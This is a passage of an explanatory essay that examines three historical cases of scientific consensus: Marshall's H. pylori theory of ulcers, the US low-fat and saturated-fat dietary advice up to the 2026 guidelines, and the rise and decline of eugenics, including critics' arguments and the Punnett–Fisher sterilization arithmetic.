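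The *number needed to treat* is how many patients must have a treatment for one of them to benefit. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' rates, so these figures give 1 ÷ (0.85 − 0.02), or about 1.2. But 2% looks too low for everyone who took the antibiotics. The National Institutes of Health panel put the cure rate for this drug combination at about 90%, and the other tenth, still infected, would presumably have relapsed about as often as the patients on ranitidine alone. The 2% therefore probably describes only the patients who were cured of the infection. Allowing for the rest:

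relapse with antibiotics ≈ (0.90 × 2%) + (0.10 × 85%) ≈ 10%

number needed to treat ≈ 1 ÷ (0.85 − 0.10) ≈ 1.3

On this more cautious estimate, giving antibiotics to four patients prevents about three relapses, which is an extraordinarily large effect for any drug.

The benefit also lasted. When researchers re-examined patients from the Perth trial after seven years, they found active ulcers in 20% of infected patients and 3% of uninfected patients. NEJM Clinician (1997) describes a Dutch study of 186 patients cured of the infection, with no documented recurrence over a median of 2.6 years.

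### The 1994 conference

In February 1994 the NIH held a conference to assess the evidence. Marshall and David Graham helped plan it, but a panel of 14 people, chosen because they had not taken sides, decided the verdict. The panel heard 22 speakers, some of them sceptical.

The panel was firmer about treatment than about cause. It recommended antibiotics in addition to acid-suppressing drugs for all infected ulcer patients, whether the ulcer was their first or a recurrence. It concluded only that the infection "appears to play an important contributory role" in causing ulcers. It explained that causation was hard to establish because there was no animal model and most infected people never get an ulcer. Its strongest evidence for a causal role was that ulcers recurred less often after treatment.

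One critic, John Graham, argued in *The Lancet* in 1995 that official bodies should not recommend treatment until someone had fulfilled Koch's postulates for ulcers. That standard seems too strict, since Koch himself could not give cholera to animals and was still sure that a bacterium caused it. Thagard argues that the third postulate, which requires producing the disease by introducing the microbe, is persuasive because it involves changing the suspected cause and watching the effect. He argues that curing a disease by removing a microbe also does this. Koch could not use that test because he had no antibiotics.

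The panel thought any causal link between the infection and stomach cancer was still uncertain, and advised against treating people to prevent the cancer. That same year, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed *H. pylori* as a human carcinogen. *Managing dangerous liaisons* now attributes roughly 80% of the most common type of stomach cancer to it.

### Doctors and patients catch up

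Many doctors were still prescribing only acid-suppressing drugs in 1996. Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that most doctors did not prescribe antibiotics for ulcers until decades after the discovery. Counting from 1983 makes the delay look worse than it was, because doctors had little trial evidence to act on for most of the first decade.

Practical reasons help explain some of the later delay. Doctors often learned about new research through newsletters and drug company announcements, and the companies had little to gain from advertising cheap generic antibiotics. The new treatment could require 15 pills a day and cause nausea and diarrhoea, while the old one reliably made patients feel better. Public knowledge was uneven, but newspapers, magazines and television covered Marshall's work, and Thagard notes that some patients had to tell their doctors about the new treatment.

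### Was Marshall a persecuted outsider?

In the popular version of the story, a lone doctor from a remote city finds the truth and the medical establishment refuses to listen. Weintraub's article opens with the claim that the medical elite were wrong and "didn't want to hear otherwise".

Marshall's theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers met some early resistance. The Australian Gastroenterology Society turned down his report for its 1983 meeting, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions. Reviewers for *The Lancet* were negative about the 1984 paper. Martin Blaser, an infectious-disease specialist, heard Marshall speak in 1983 and thought, "This guy is a madman". Marshall came to believe that the theory would not be accepted until there was a new generation of gastroenterologists.

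The same year, Marshall presented the findings in Brussels at a workshop on a related group of bacteria, and several microbiologists then found the organism in their own patients. Microbiologists had no theory of ulcers to defend, and once they took the idea seriously, gastroenterologists began to take it more seriously too. Blaser became one of the leading researchers on *H. pylori*. Some scientists set out to prove Marshall wrong and ended up confirming the link.

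The resistance was also partly reasonable. Thagard describes the evidence in the mid-1980s as meagre, and says that even gastroenterologists who found the idea interesting were annoyed when people pushed it at conferences without careful experiments. The makers of Tagamet and Zantac had a great deal to lose but, according to Thagard, did not fight the theory. Pfizer, another drug company, and Australia's national medical research council helped pay for the 1988 trial. Marshall also relied on pathologists, microbiologists and an electron microscopist for the research.

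Atwood also argues that dogma is a poor explanation for why doctors missed the infection even in the decades before Marshall. Flexible endoscopes, which made it easy to take stomach samples from living patients, became widely available only in the late 1970s. *H. pylori* grows slowly and only in air with very little oxygen, and nobody grew any species of its family until 1968. In the same period doctors accepted that bacteria cause Lyme disease, Legionnaires' disease and toxic shock syndrome, so they were willing to consider new bacterial causes.

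That accounts well for why nobody identified the bacterium earlier, but less well for the case of John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner whom Atwood also describes. From 1958 Lykoudis treated ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics, and he eventually claimed to have treated about 30,000 patients with nearly perfect results. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a paper from him in 1966. In 1967 he asked the Greek health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would get the mixture and 50 the usual treatment, but the government refused, and a disciplinary committee later fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, two years before the Perth team grew the bacterium.

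Atwood thinks this was probably unfair, but points out that Lykoudis never identified a microbe and that, without hindsight, he looks much like a quack with grateful patients. Regulators had good reason not to approve the pill on that evidence, but much less reason to refuse the trial, which needed neither an endoscope nor a culture because doctors could already see ulcers on X-rays. Lykoudis fits the story of the persecuted outsider better than Marshall, who shared a Nobel Prize with Warren in 2005.

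### What survived of the old view

Doctors came to see ulcers as an infectious disease, but much of what they had believed about acid was right. The infection appears to increase acid secretion, which may be one way it causes ulcers in the duodenum. Suppressing acid still helps. In a 1995 Dutch trial, bismuth and two antibiotics cured 83% of patients, and adding the acid-suppressing drug omeprazole raised this to 98%.

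Bacteria don't cause every ulcer either. Aspirin, ibuprofen and similar anti-inflammatory drugs cause roughly a third of stomach ulcers, and a rare disorder called Zollinger-Ellison syndrome causes others by making the stomach produce far too much acid. About half the world's people carry *H. pylori* and most of them never get an ulcer, so the researchers of 1950 were also right that a patient's resistance matters.

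## Was the advice to eat less fat a consensus, and has it been overturned?

In 1980 the US government began telling Americans to avoid too much fat, and by 1990 it had set a limit of 30% of calories. It raised the limit to 35% in 2005 and dropped it in 2015. Only part of the advice has been withdrawn, although many people concluded that the experts had been wrong about fat. The government has also dropped its limit on cholesterol in food, but it still advises a limit on saturated fat, the kind common in butter, cheese and fatty meat. Researchers dispute how much good that limit does.

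| Claim | A Senate committee's goal in 1977 | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Total fat | Cut it from about 40% of calories to 30% | Federal guidelines raised the limit to 35% in 2005 and dropped it in 2015 |
| Saturated fat | Cut it to about 10% of calories | The 10% limit remains |
| Cholesterol in food | Cut it to about 300 mg a day | Federal guidelines dropped the number in 2015 |
| What replaces the fat | Eat more whole grains, fruit and vegetables, and get more of the remaining fat from unsaturated sources | Some trials favour polyunsaturated oils, but others found no benefit |

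### From Ancel Keys to the federal guidelines

In the 1950s Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that fatty diets explained why heart attacks were so common in rich countries. His idea became the *diet-heart hypothesis*, which holds that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, and that the cholesterol builds up in artery walls and narrows the arteries, leading to heart attacks. Keys's early evidence included a graph of six countries in which deaths from heart disease rose with fat consumption. In 1957 Jacob Yerushalmy and Herman Hilleboe replied that figures were available for 22 countries, and that the link was much weaker when all 22 were included.

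Keys then organised a much better study, the Seven Countries Study, which began in 1958 and followed nearly 13,000 middle-aged men in 16 communities. More men died of heart disease in the communities that ate more saturated fat, such as eastern Finland, than in Crete or Japan. The Cretans got roughly 40% of their calories from fat, mostly olive oil, which was already a good reason not to treat all fats alike. The study was weaker evidence that saturated fat caused the deaths, because the communities differed in many other ways and there were only 16 of them.

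In 1977 a Senate committee chaired by George McGovern turned the hypothesis into national advice in *Dietary Goals for the United States*. At a hearing in July, Robert Olson of St. Louis University pleaded for more research before anyone made announcements to the public. McGovern answered, in footage used by Retro Report, that senators don't have the luxury of "waiting until every last shred of evidence is in". Three senators acknowledged in the second edition, later that year, that the first had been controversial. In 1980 the government issued the first Dietary Guidelines for Americans, which advised people to avoid too much fat, saturated fat and cholesterol.

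Some people blame the sugar industry for the advice to eat less fat. In a 2016 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz described letters from the 1960s showing that a sugar trade group had paid Harvard nutritionists, without public disclosure, for a 1967 review that played down sugar's part in heart disease and blamed fat and cholesterol. One of those nutritionists, Mark Hegsted, later advised McGovern's committee. The letters show that industry money influenced one prominent review, but they don't show that the evidence against saturated fat was false or that the industry created the consensus. The 1977 goals also included eating much less sugar, which was against the industry's interests.

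### The dissent of 1980

A few months after the first guidelines came out, the Food and Nutrition Board, which set the official recommended allowances for vitamins and other nutrients, published *Toward Healthful Diets*. The board was part of the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the government. It declined to advise the general public to eat less cholesterol because, it said, nobody had proved that doing so would consistently lower rates of heart disease. It recommended a moderate, varied diet for healthy adults and a doctor's supervision for people at high risk.

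*National Academy of Sciences' Reports On Diet And Health* (1984), by the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes how the statement came about. The Department of Agriculture had been negotiating to pay the board to review the science behind the Senate's goals, but withdrew in February 1978. The board went ahead with about $10,000 of its own money. Critics accused the board of having conflicts of interest and of telling people they could eat as much fat as they liked. The board's members denied both charges.

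Critics also pointed out that the board had advised everyone to eat less salt, though they considered the evidence against salt weaker than the evidence against fat. A board member replied that people eat far more salt than they need and that the excess serves no purpose. That argument is reasonable, but it doesn't meet the standard of proof the board had demanded for cholesterol.

The GAO interviewed 20 scientists and doctors and concluded that much of the disagreement was about how much evidence public advice requires. The board's members wanted proof that a change of diet was safe and effective before anyone recommended it. Others thought that consistent evidence from many sources was enough if the diseases were common and the change had no known risk. The GAO also noted that most scientists agreed that high blood cholesterol raises the risk of heart disease, but not all agreed that changing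 one's diet could prevent arteries from clogging. So in 1980 several official bodies agreed on the recommendation, while experts still disputed the empirical claim behind it.

The advice gained support over the next decade. In 1982 another Academy committee recommended eating less fat, this time to prevent cancer. In 1984 researchers reported that a cholesterol-lowering drug had reduced heart attacks. A consensus conference of the National Institutes of Health then recommended a low-fat diet for nearly everyone, though the trial had not tested a diet. The National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, began its 1989 study of diet and disease by acknowledging a lack of consensus, but ended by recommending that people get no more than 30% of their calories from fat. By then there was nearly a consensus on the recommendation, at least among the committees that issued such advice.

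### Total fat and cholesterol in food

The best test of cutting total fat came much later, in the Women's Health Initiative. Researchers randomly assigned 48,835 American women aged 50 to 79 either to their usual diet or to a programme that taught them to cut fat to 20% of calories and eat more fruit, vegetables and grains. After six years, the share of calories from fat was about 8 percentage points lower in the programme group than in the usual-diet group.

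In 2006 Barbara Howard and colleagues reported in *JAMA* that the programme had made almost no difference to heart disease after about eight years. The rate in the low-fat group was 0.97 times the rate in the comparison group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.90 to 1.06, which is compatible with no effect because it includes 1. Strokes were no rarer either. This is strong evidence that a low-fat diet does little for the hearts of women that age, but much weaker evidence about saturated fat, which fell by only about 3 percentage points because the programme did not focus on the type of fat.

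Federal guidelines had already replaced the 30% ceiling with a range of 20 to 35% in 2005, and the 2015 edition set no limit on total fat in its main recommendations.

The 300 mg limit on cholesterol was dropped at the same time. The body makes cholesterol itself, and the GAO noted in a 1984 report that the amount in the blood is not directly proportional to the amount eaten. The government's advisory committee concluded in 2015 that people no longer needed to worry about eating too much of it. The guidelines that followed were more cautious and still advised eating as little as possible, partly because many foods high in cholesterol are also high in saturated fat. The board's refusal in 1980 to recommend a limit therefore looks better now than it did to its critics.

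### The Minnesota trial

The diet-heart hypothesis predicts that people who swap saturated fat for vegetable oil will have fewer heart attacks. The largest trial of that swap ran from 1968 to 1973 in one nursing home and six state mental hospitals in Minnesota. Ivan Frantz led it, with Keys as his deputy. Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered much of the trial's unpublished data from magnetic tapes and paper files.

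The researchers had randomly assigned 9,423 patients to a diet high in animal fat or to a similar-looking one made with corn oil and corn-oil margarine. The corn-oil diet cut saturated fat from 18.5% of calories to 9.2%. It lowered blood cholesterol by 13.8%, compared with 1% in the other group, but did not reduce deaths.

Ramsden and colleagues also found that patients whose cholesterol fell more were more likely to die, with a 22% higher risk for each drop of 30 mg/dL. One explanation is that serious illness lowers cholesterol in old people, so some of those whose cholesterol dropped were already dying. This is likelier than the conclusion some people drew, that lowering cholesterol with vegetable oil is dangerous, because the pattern was just as strong among patients on the animal-fat diet and was absent in patients under 65.

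The lack of benefit is harder to dismiss, but patients stayed in the trial only while they were in hospital, and only about a quarter ate the diets for a year or more. Artery disease develops over decades, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Autopsies found signs of a heart attack in 41% of the corn oil group and 22% of the other group, but Ramsden and colleagues could recover only 149 of the 295 autopsy files and warn against drawing conclusions from them.

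Frantz did not publish the main results until 1989, and he left out several planned analyses. According to *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, he reported nearly the same rate of heart attacks and sudden deaths on both diets, with 27.2 per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the other diet. Ramsden and colleagues suggest that the researchers may have wanted to work out whether the theory was wrong or the trial was flawed, and that journals might have rejected the results. The main results were still unpublished when McGovern's committee wrote its goals, four years after the trial ended.

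Ramsden's team had earlier recovered data from a trial in Sydney, in which 458 men with recent heart trouble either ate more safflower oil and margarine or got no specific advice. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* reports that 17.6% of the men in the safflower group died, compared with 11.8% of the others, but it also describes the trial as weak in many ways. When Ramsden's team combined the Minnesota and Sydney trials with three others, they found no sign that these oils prevented deaths from heart disease, but the confidence interval ran from 17% fewer such deaths to 54% more.

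### Pooling the trials

Other researchers have pooled the trials and reached more favourable results. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, considered only trials that lasted at least two years and left out the Minnesota trial. Its *Effect of cutting down on the saturated fat we eat*, a 2020 review by Lee Hooper and colleagues, covers 15 trials with 56,675 people. Cutting saturated fat lowered the risk of having any cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, by 17% (95% confidence interval 2 to 30%), but had little or no effect on deaths.

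In the review, the estimated number needed to treat is 56 for people without heart disease over about four years, which works out to about 18 fewer events per 1,000 people. The number needed to treat for antibiotics for ulcers is about 1.3. Someone who cuts saturated fat has little chance of noticing any benefit, and researchers need very large trials to detect one.

Doctors have interpreted this review in opposite ways. Bell and Culp (2022), in *Reduction in Saturated Fat Intake for Cardiovascular Disease*, summarised it for family doctors as "No one was helped", because it shows no clear reduction in deaths, heart attacks or strokes when each is counted separately. *Reducing Saturated Fat Intake to Decrease the Risk of Cardiovascular Disease*, in the same journal, cites the same review but advises people to avoid foods high in saturated fat. The disagreement is largely about how much weight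 to give the combined count of events, the only measure that clearly improved.

Critics also argue that the combined result is fragile. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health* notes that the result loses statistical significance when limited to trials that succeeded in reducing saturated fat. This is a fair warning, but dropping trials also widens the margin of error, so losing significance is not evidence that there was no effect. Hooper and colleagues found that the benefit was larger in trials where people cut more saturated fat and their cholesterol fell further, as the diet-heart hypothesis predicts.

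### Why baseline risk and the replacement matter

In *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake*, Steen, Klatt and colleagues (2025) pooled 17 trials with 66,337 people and calculated the benefit separately for people at low and high risk. They estimated that cutting saturated fat reduces non-fatal heart attacks by 14%, though the confidence interval ran from a 30% reduction to a 6% increase. Their estimates for deaths and strokes were also favourable but uncertain.

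The same percentage reduction helps people at high risk much more:

heart attacks prevented = heart attacks expected × share prevented

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in 1,000 low-risk people and 100 in 1,000 high-risk people would have a non-fatal heart attack within five years. A 14% reduction would prevent about 3 heart attacks in the low-risk group and 14 in the high-risk group. Steen and colleagues had decided that a benefit was important if it prevented at least 10 non-fatal events per 1,000 people over five years. By that standard, they found important benefits for high-risk people and little or no benefit for low-risk people.

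A small benefit for each person can still add up across a population. An expert who responded to the study through the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, argued that eating less saturated fat helps prevent heart disease in the whole population. That may well be right over a lifetime, but the trials could not test it in five years.

It also matters what people eat instead of saturated fat. When people replaced it with polyunsaturated fat, the kind in corn, soybean and sunflower oil, Steen and colleagues estimated that non-fatal heart attacks fell by 25% (95% confidence interval 1 to 42%). In the high-risk example above, that would prevent 25 heart attacks per 1,000 people instead of 14. They rate their confidence in this difference as only moderate. Hooper and colleagues found no significant difference between replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat and replacing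 it with carbohydrate, and the Minnesota trial found no benefit from corn oil.

The choice of comparison may also explain why studies that track what people eat, without assigning them a diet, often find no significant link between saturated fat and heart disease. *Revisiting the Evidence Underlying Dietary Recommendations on Saturated Fats and Cardiovascular Disease*, a 2026 synthesis of 32 earlier reviews, reports that most of them found no such link. But six analyses that compared saturated fat specifically with polyunsaturated fat suggested that saturated fat was worse. If people who eat little saturated fat eat more white bread and sugar, a study could find no difference between them and people who eat a lot of butter, even if both groups would do better with vegetable oil.

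Reviewers may also be wrong to treat saturated fat as one thing. *Foods to Prevent Cardiometabolic Disease* criticizes pooled analyses for usually assuming that different saturated fats have similar effects and that the source of the fat, such as yogurt or sausage, hardly matters.

### The 2026 guidelines

In January 2026 the US government issued the *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced, "We are ending the war on saturated fats," according to Food Tank's *New Dietary Guidelines Focus on Reducing Processed Foods and Promoting Whole Foods* (2026). But the new edition still limits saturated fat to 10% of calories, and states that more high-quality research is needed on which fats are best for long-term health.

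The advice about particular foods changed more. The guidelines still put olive oil first for cooking, but now offer butter and beef tallow as alternatives. They encourage full-fat dairy and list it, along with meat, among the sources of healthy fats, as the American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up* (2026) points out.

It is hard to follow this advice and stay within the limit. On 2,000 calories a day, the 10% limit is 200 calories, or about 22 grams of saturated fat. Three cups of whole milk contain about 14 grams and a tablespoon of butter about 7, which leaves almost nothing for meat or cheese.

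The American Heart Association welcomed the advice to cut back on sugary drinks. But it warned that the wording on red meat could lead people to eat too much saturated fat, and it continued to recommend low-fat and fat-free dairy, according to ConsultantLive's *New Dietary Guidelines Draw Criticism*. The association's limit on saturated fat is stricter, at less than 6% of calories. More than 80% of Americans get over 10% of their calories from saturated fat, according to *The Facts on Fat*, from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group.

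Other critics objected to how the government reached its advice. The advisory committee for this edition had reaffirmed the link between saturated fat and heart disease, but the administration commissioned a separate review. That review, *The Scientific Foundation for the Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, faults the committee for framing its analysis "through a health equity lens". In a letter that CSPI (2026) published, doctors and researchers complained that one person had written much of the new review, and that most of its authors had relevant conflicts of interest. The American Society for Nutrition's *ASN seeks transparency on the scientific process behind the new Dietary Guidelines* warns that bypassing the usual process could undermine confidence in the advice and the science behind it. So the 2026 guidelines are a poor measure of what nutrition scientists agree on, even where they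 repeat the old limit.

Heart specialists have also begun to put less emphasis on single nutrients. In September 2026, the American College of Cardiology announced in *ACC Scientific Statement Says Overall Diet Quality Key to Maintaining Heart Health* (2026) that a healthy overall diet matters more than any one nutrient or food.

### A failed consensus or an overbroad one?

People who think the consensus failed have a strong case. Officials advised a whole country to eat less fat before any trial had shown that a low-fat diet prevents heart disease, and over the objections of the board that set the country's nutrient allowances. The largest trial of replacing saturated fat had already ended without showing a benefit. Yamada, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Saturated Fat Restriction for Cardiovascular Disease Prevention*, write that the limit on saturated fat still rests mainly on observational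 studies. The advice may also have done harm if it led people to replace fat with sugar and white flour, though it is hard to tell how much of the later rise in obesity that explains.

Defenders reply that the advice was always mainly about saturated fat. The Seven Countries Study linked heart disease to saturated fat, and the Senate committee's 10% goal is still the federal limit, even under a health secretary who wanted to end the "war" on saturated fat. The committee had also recommended whole grains rather than low-fat biscuits. Trials consistently show that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated oil lowers blood cholesterol, and large trials of statins show that lowering cholesterol prevents heart attacks. Vegetable oil might not work as well as a statin, but it would be surprising if the lower cholesterol did no good.

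The critics seem right about total fat. Committees set a limit without good evidence that it would help, and their successors reversed the recommendation by withdrawing it. The same happened with the 300 mg limit on cholesterol, although officials still advise moderation. The defenders have the better case on saturated fat, since no new consensus has formed that it is harmless. But experts still disagree about how much a healthy person gains by eating less of it. The 1980 dissenters' view has held up fairly well on that question. They recommended moderation for healthy people and medical supervision for those at high risk, and Steen and colleagues likewise found important benefits only in the high-risk group.

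## How did eugenics pass for mainstream science, and what ended it?

Eugenics was a movement to improve the human population by influencing who had children. The English scientist Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. By the 1920s the movement had professors, journals, international congresses and, in many American states, laws that let officials sterilize people against their will. Few people would defend those laws today, and geneticists have abandoned the theory behind them. Like the advice to eat less fat, eugenics combined a factual claim with a recommendation, and the two lost support at different times and for different reasons.

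### What eugenicists claimed

Eugenicists made the empirical claim that complex traits such as intelligence, criminality and a tendency to poverty are inherited in a simple way, and that upbringing makes little lasting difference. Reginald Punnett, a Cambridge geneticist, wrote in a 1905 textbook that "Education is to man what manure is to the pea". Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues (2026) quote the line in *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*, a history requested by Britain's main professional body for geneticists.

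The favourite example was "feeblemindedness", a loose label for intellectual disability that officials also applied to many people who were merely poor or badly behaved. The American psychologist Henry Goddard published family trees that seemed to show it was *recessive*, meaning a child develops it only after inheriting the same gene from both parents. People with one copy of such a gene are *carriers*, who seem unaffected but can pass it on. Doctors also took Goddard's wider claims seriously. Duggan (1915), reviewing his book *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences* in a medical journal, repeated as fact his claim that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feebleminded.

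The moral and political claim was that the state should control who has children, by locking people up during their fertile years, forbidding them to marry or sterilizing them. Writers often moved from the first claim to the second without an argument. In *Feeble-mindedness*, another review of Goddard's work, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* called the condition largely hereditary and concluded, "With society is the responsibility for protecting itself." But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. Haemophilia, for example, runs in families, but that doesn't give governments the right to sterilize people who have it.

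### How mainstream was it?

The Eugenics Record Office, which opened in 1910 at Cold Spring Harbor, New York, was the centre of American eugenics. The Harriman family paid for it at first, and the Carnegie Institution of Washington, a major funder of science, took over in 1916. The office's director, Charles Davenport, had taught at Harvard and belonged to the National Academy of Sciences. Fieldworkers for the office collected family histories, often from local gossip, and Davenport looked for patterns of inheritance in data like these. Allen (2011) reports in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* that Davenport traced a love of the sea in naval officers' families to a single recessive gene. He also published family trees for pellagra, which is caused by a vitamin deficiency.

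The Eugenics Education Society, founded in Britain in 1907, had more than 1,000 members by the First World War. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, welcomed delegates to the first International Eugenics Congress in London in 1912. In 1919 he became the first president of the Genetical Society, the body for British geneticists.

Students learned eugenics from textbooks and university courses. Harvard's press printed *Genetics and Eugenics*, a textbook by the Harvard zoologist Castle (1916), five times in five years. *Applied Eugenics*, a 1918 textbook by Paul Popenoe and Roswell Johnson, appeared in a social science series alongside introductions to economics and sociology. *Evangelizing Eugenics* (Kohlman, 2018) documents that the American Eugenics Society's journal ran a feature on universities and the eugenics courses they taught, and reported on "Fitter Family" contests at state fairs.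 Steven Selden, a historian of education, found eugenic ideas in high school biology textbooks into the 1940s and 1950s, long after many geneticists had criticised them.

Eugenics had supporters on both the left and the right. Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, was a conservative who wanted educated families to have more children. J. B. S. Haldane, a geneticist who later became a Communist, also thought society could use eugenics well, though he believed science justified much of what Americans did in its name about as little as Christianity justified the Inquisition.

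Eugenics received its strongest official endorsement from the US Supreme Court in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). Aided by geneticists' testimony, the court voted eight to one to uphold a Virginia law that allowed the forced sterilization of people in state institutions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote of Carrie Buck, her mother and her baby daughter that "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." The historian Paul Lombardo later disputed that description in his book on the case, *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*.

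Historians usually estimate that American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and that Nazi Germany sterilized about 400,000. Sweden sterilized roughly 63,000 between the 1930s and the 1970s, though some had asked for the operation and it is hard to tell how freely others agreed.

### The critics

Some of the earliest attacks came from other eugenicists. Karl Pearson, who ran the Galton Laboratory in London, doubted that simple genetic rules explained much about people. In 1913 a colleague there, David Heron, accused Davenport and his allies of collecting data to fit their theory. When two apparently normal parents had a "feebleminded" child, the researchers assumed that both parents were carriers, then searched the family's past for relatives they could call feebleminded.

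Heron also objected to the eugenic rule that "weakness should marry strength". The Legacies of Eugenics project's *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect* explains that if the condition were recessive, these marriages would produce children who seemed normal but carried the gene. The rule would therefore hide the problem instead of solving it.

The anthropologist Franz Boas complained in 1916 that eugenicists assumed most traits were hereditary, which was what they needed to prove. In a 1925 essay in Boas, Herskovits and colleagues (2014), *Boasian Critiques of Race in The Nation*, he argued that family lines within any race differ so much that many would fit equally well in another. By then, Congress had passed the 1924 law restricting immigration from southern and eastern Europe.

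Harry Laughlin, who managed the Eugenics Record Office under Davenport, had given Congress figures that seemed to show immigrants from those regions were unusually prone to crime. In 1924, Joseph Gilman of the University of Pittsburgh showed that the figures were flawed. Laughlin had counted prisoners in 1921 but compared them with the population in 1910, before many of the immigrants had arrived, which made their crime rate look higher. He had also ignored age and sex, although most prisoners were young men and so were many new immigrants.

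Thomas Hunt Morgan, the leading American geneticist, objected mainly that eugenicists claimed to know far more than they did. He thought it "extravagant" to attribute feeblemindedness to a single gene when nobody had properly defined the condition. In *Evolution and Genetics*, Morgan (1925) pointed out that families pass on poverty and bad habits as well as genes, and recommended social reform first. But he suspected that some differences in mental ability were genetic, and thought that eliminating a few extreme disorders might improve the human average.

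The public heard little of geneticists' doubts about eugenics before 1925. In 1915 Morgan quit a committee of the American Breeders' Association because he thought its claims went beyond the evidence, but he told only Davenport, by letter, according to Allen. When the Carnegie Institution's president asked geneticists in 1923 about the work at Cold Spring Harbor, they told him that most of it was second- or third-rate. So a count of published opinions in 1920 would have overstated how much geneticists agreed with eugenic claims.

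Open criticism became much more common after the immigration law and *Buck v. Bell*. Raymond Pearl, a Johns Hopkins biologist who had once supported eugenics, wrote in a popular magazine in 1927 that eugenicists were passing off class and race prejudice as science. Hermann Muller, a left-wing geneticist, argued at the 1932 eugenics congress that nobody could compare people's genes fairly while their living conditions were so unequal. He still hoped for a eugenics programme in a more equal society.

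Catholics attacked the moral claim. Pierce Butler, the only justice to dissent in *Buck v. Bell*, was Catholic, though he gave no reasons for his dissent. In 1930 Pope Pius XI condemned compulsory sterilization, arguing that governments have no direct power over the bodies of innocent people. His objection did not depend on Davenport being wrong about genetics.

### Would sterilization have worked?

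In 1917 Punnett calculated how quickly sterilization could reduce a recessive condition. Suppose that a share *q* of all copies of a gene are the harmful version, and that people choose partners without regard to it. Then a share *q*² of people have two copies and the condition, and 2*q*(1 − *q*) are carriers. If nobody with the condition has children, the harmful copies in the next generation all come from carriers, who pass the gene on half the time:

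new frequency = *q*(1 − *q*) ÷ [(1 − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] = *q* ÷ (1 + *q*)

Repeating the step gives the frequency after *n* generations:

*q* ÷ (1 + *nq*)

The frequency halves when *nq* equals 1. If *q* is 0.01, that takes 100 generations, or roughly 2,500 years. *Selection against the recessive*, a set of genetics course notes, gives the same number of generations. Progress is slow because only 1 person in 10,000 has the condition, while about 1 in 50 is a carrier. Sterilizing everyone with the condition would leave 99% of the harmful copies untouched.

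Punnett applied this to feeblemindedness, which he took to affect 3 people in 1,000. He estimated that it would take more than 250 generations, or about 8,000 years, to reduce the rate to 1 in 100,000. Opponents of sterilization were delighted, but Punnett, a committed eugenicist, concluded that eugenicists needed to find the carriers and restrict their reproduction too.

Fisher replied in 1924. He used Punnett's assumptions but calculated how much the number of affected people would fall in the first few generations. He found a fall of 17.4% after one generation and more than 40% after three. *Defective data* (Aylward and McGuire, 2025) describes how the Eugenics Society, formerly the Eugenics Education Society, distributed thousands of copies of his article. Some supporters exaggerated the figure. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race*, a 1929 address by the president of a Bristol medical society,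 credited Fisher with predicting a fall of one third in the first generation.

Punnett and Fisher were both right about the arithmetic. Fisher's 17.4% follows from the same formula, but only if 1 person in 100 has the condition to begin with:

| People affected at the start | *q* | Fall in the number affected after one generation | Generations needed to halve *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 17.4% | 10 |
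| 3 in 1,000 | 0.055 | 10.1% | 18 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 2.0% | 100 |

Fisher also challenged Punnett's assumptions. He argued that feebleminded people tended to have children with each other, which would concentrate the gene in fewer families and make sterilization more effective, and he thought several genes were probably involved.

Doctors who worked with intellectually disabled people were unimpressed. The psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold called Fisher's figure an "absurdity". He pointed out that only about 5% of the people doctors had certified as "mentally deficient" had parents with the same diagnosis, so sterilizing the parents could have prevented at most about 5% of cases. Within months the Eugenics Society had removed the figure from its main pamphlet, and in July 1931 Parliament rejected the society's bill for voluntary sterilization by 167 votes to 89.

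Tredgold's objection was the most damaging because it rested on evidence about actual families. The mathematics could show how fast a recessive condition would decline, but not whether feeblemindedness was recessive.

### Why eugenics declined

Scientists have often credited better genetics with ending eugenics. In 1924 Herbert Jennings of Johns Hopkins said the doctrine that each trait comes from one gene was dead, and explained that the same genes can have very different results in different conditions. In 1938 the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose published a study of 1,280 people with intellectual disabilities and found a wide variety of causes, some genetic and some environmental. Penrose also studied phenylketonuria, a disorder that really is recessive. A special diet from infancy can now prevent most of the disability it causes, so even simple inheritance does not make education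 or medicine useless.

Aylward and colleagues argue that advances in genetics helped both supporters and opponents of eugenics. Fisher used a more complicated account of inheritance to make sterilization look more promising, while Penrose later used Fisher's own statistical methods to argue against it. Few leading eugenicists changed their minds. Goddard did, as did Carl Brigham, a psychologist who had attributed immigrants' low scores on army intelligence tests to heredity, but Allen finds that Davenport and Laughlin hardly changed their views.

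Scientific criticism probably had more effect on the research's funders. Reviewers told the Carnegie Institution in the 1930s that the Eugenics Record Office was spending heavily on indexing records that might never be useful. The institution stopped funding the office at the end of 1939. The Depression had already reduced the money available for eugenics and shown that people could fall into poverty for reasons unrelated to their genes.

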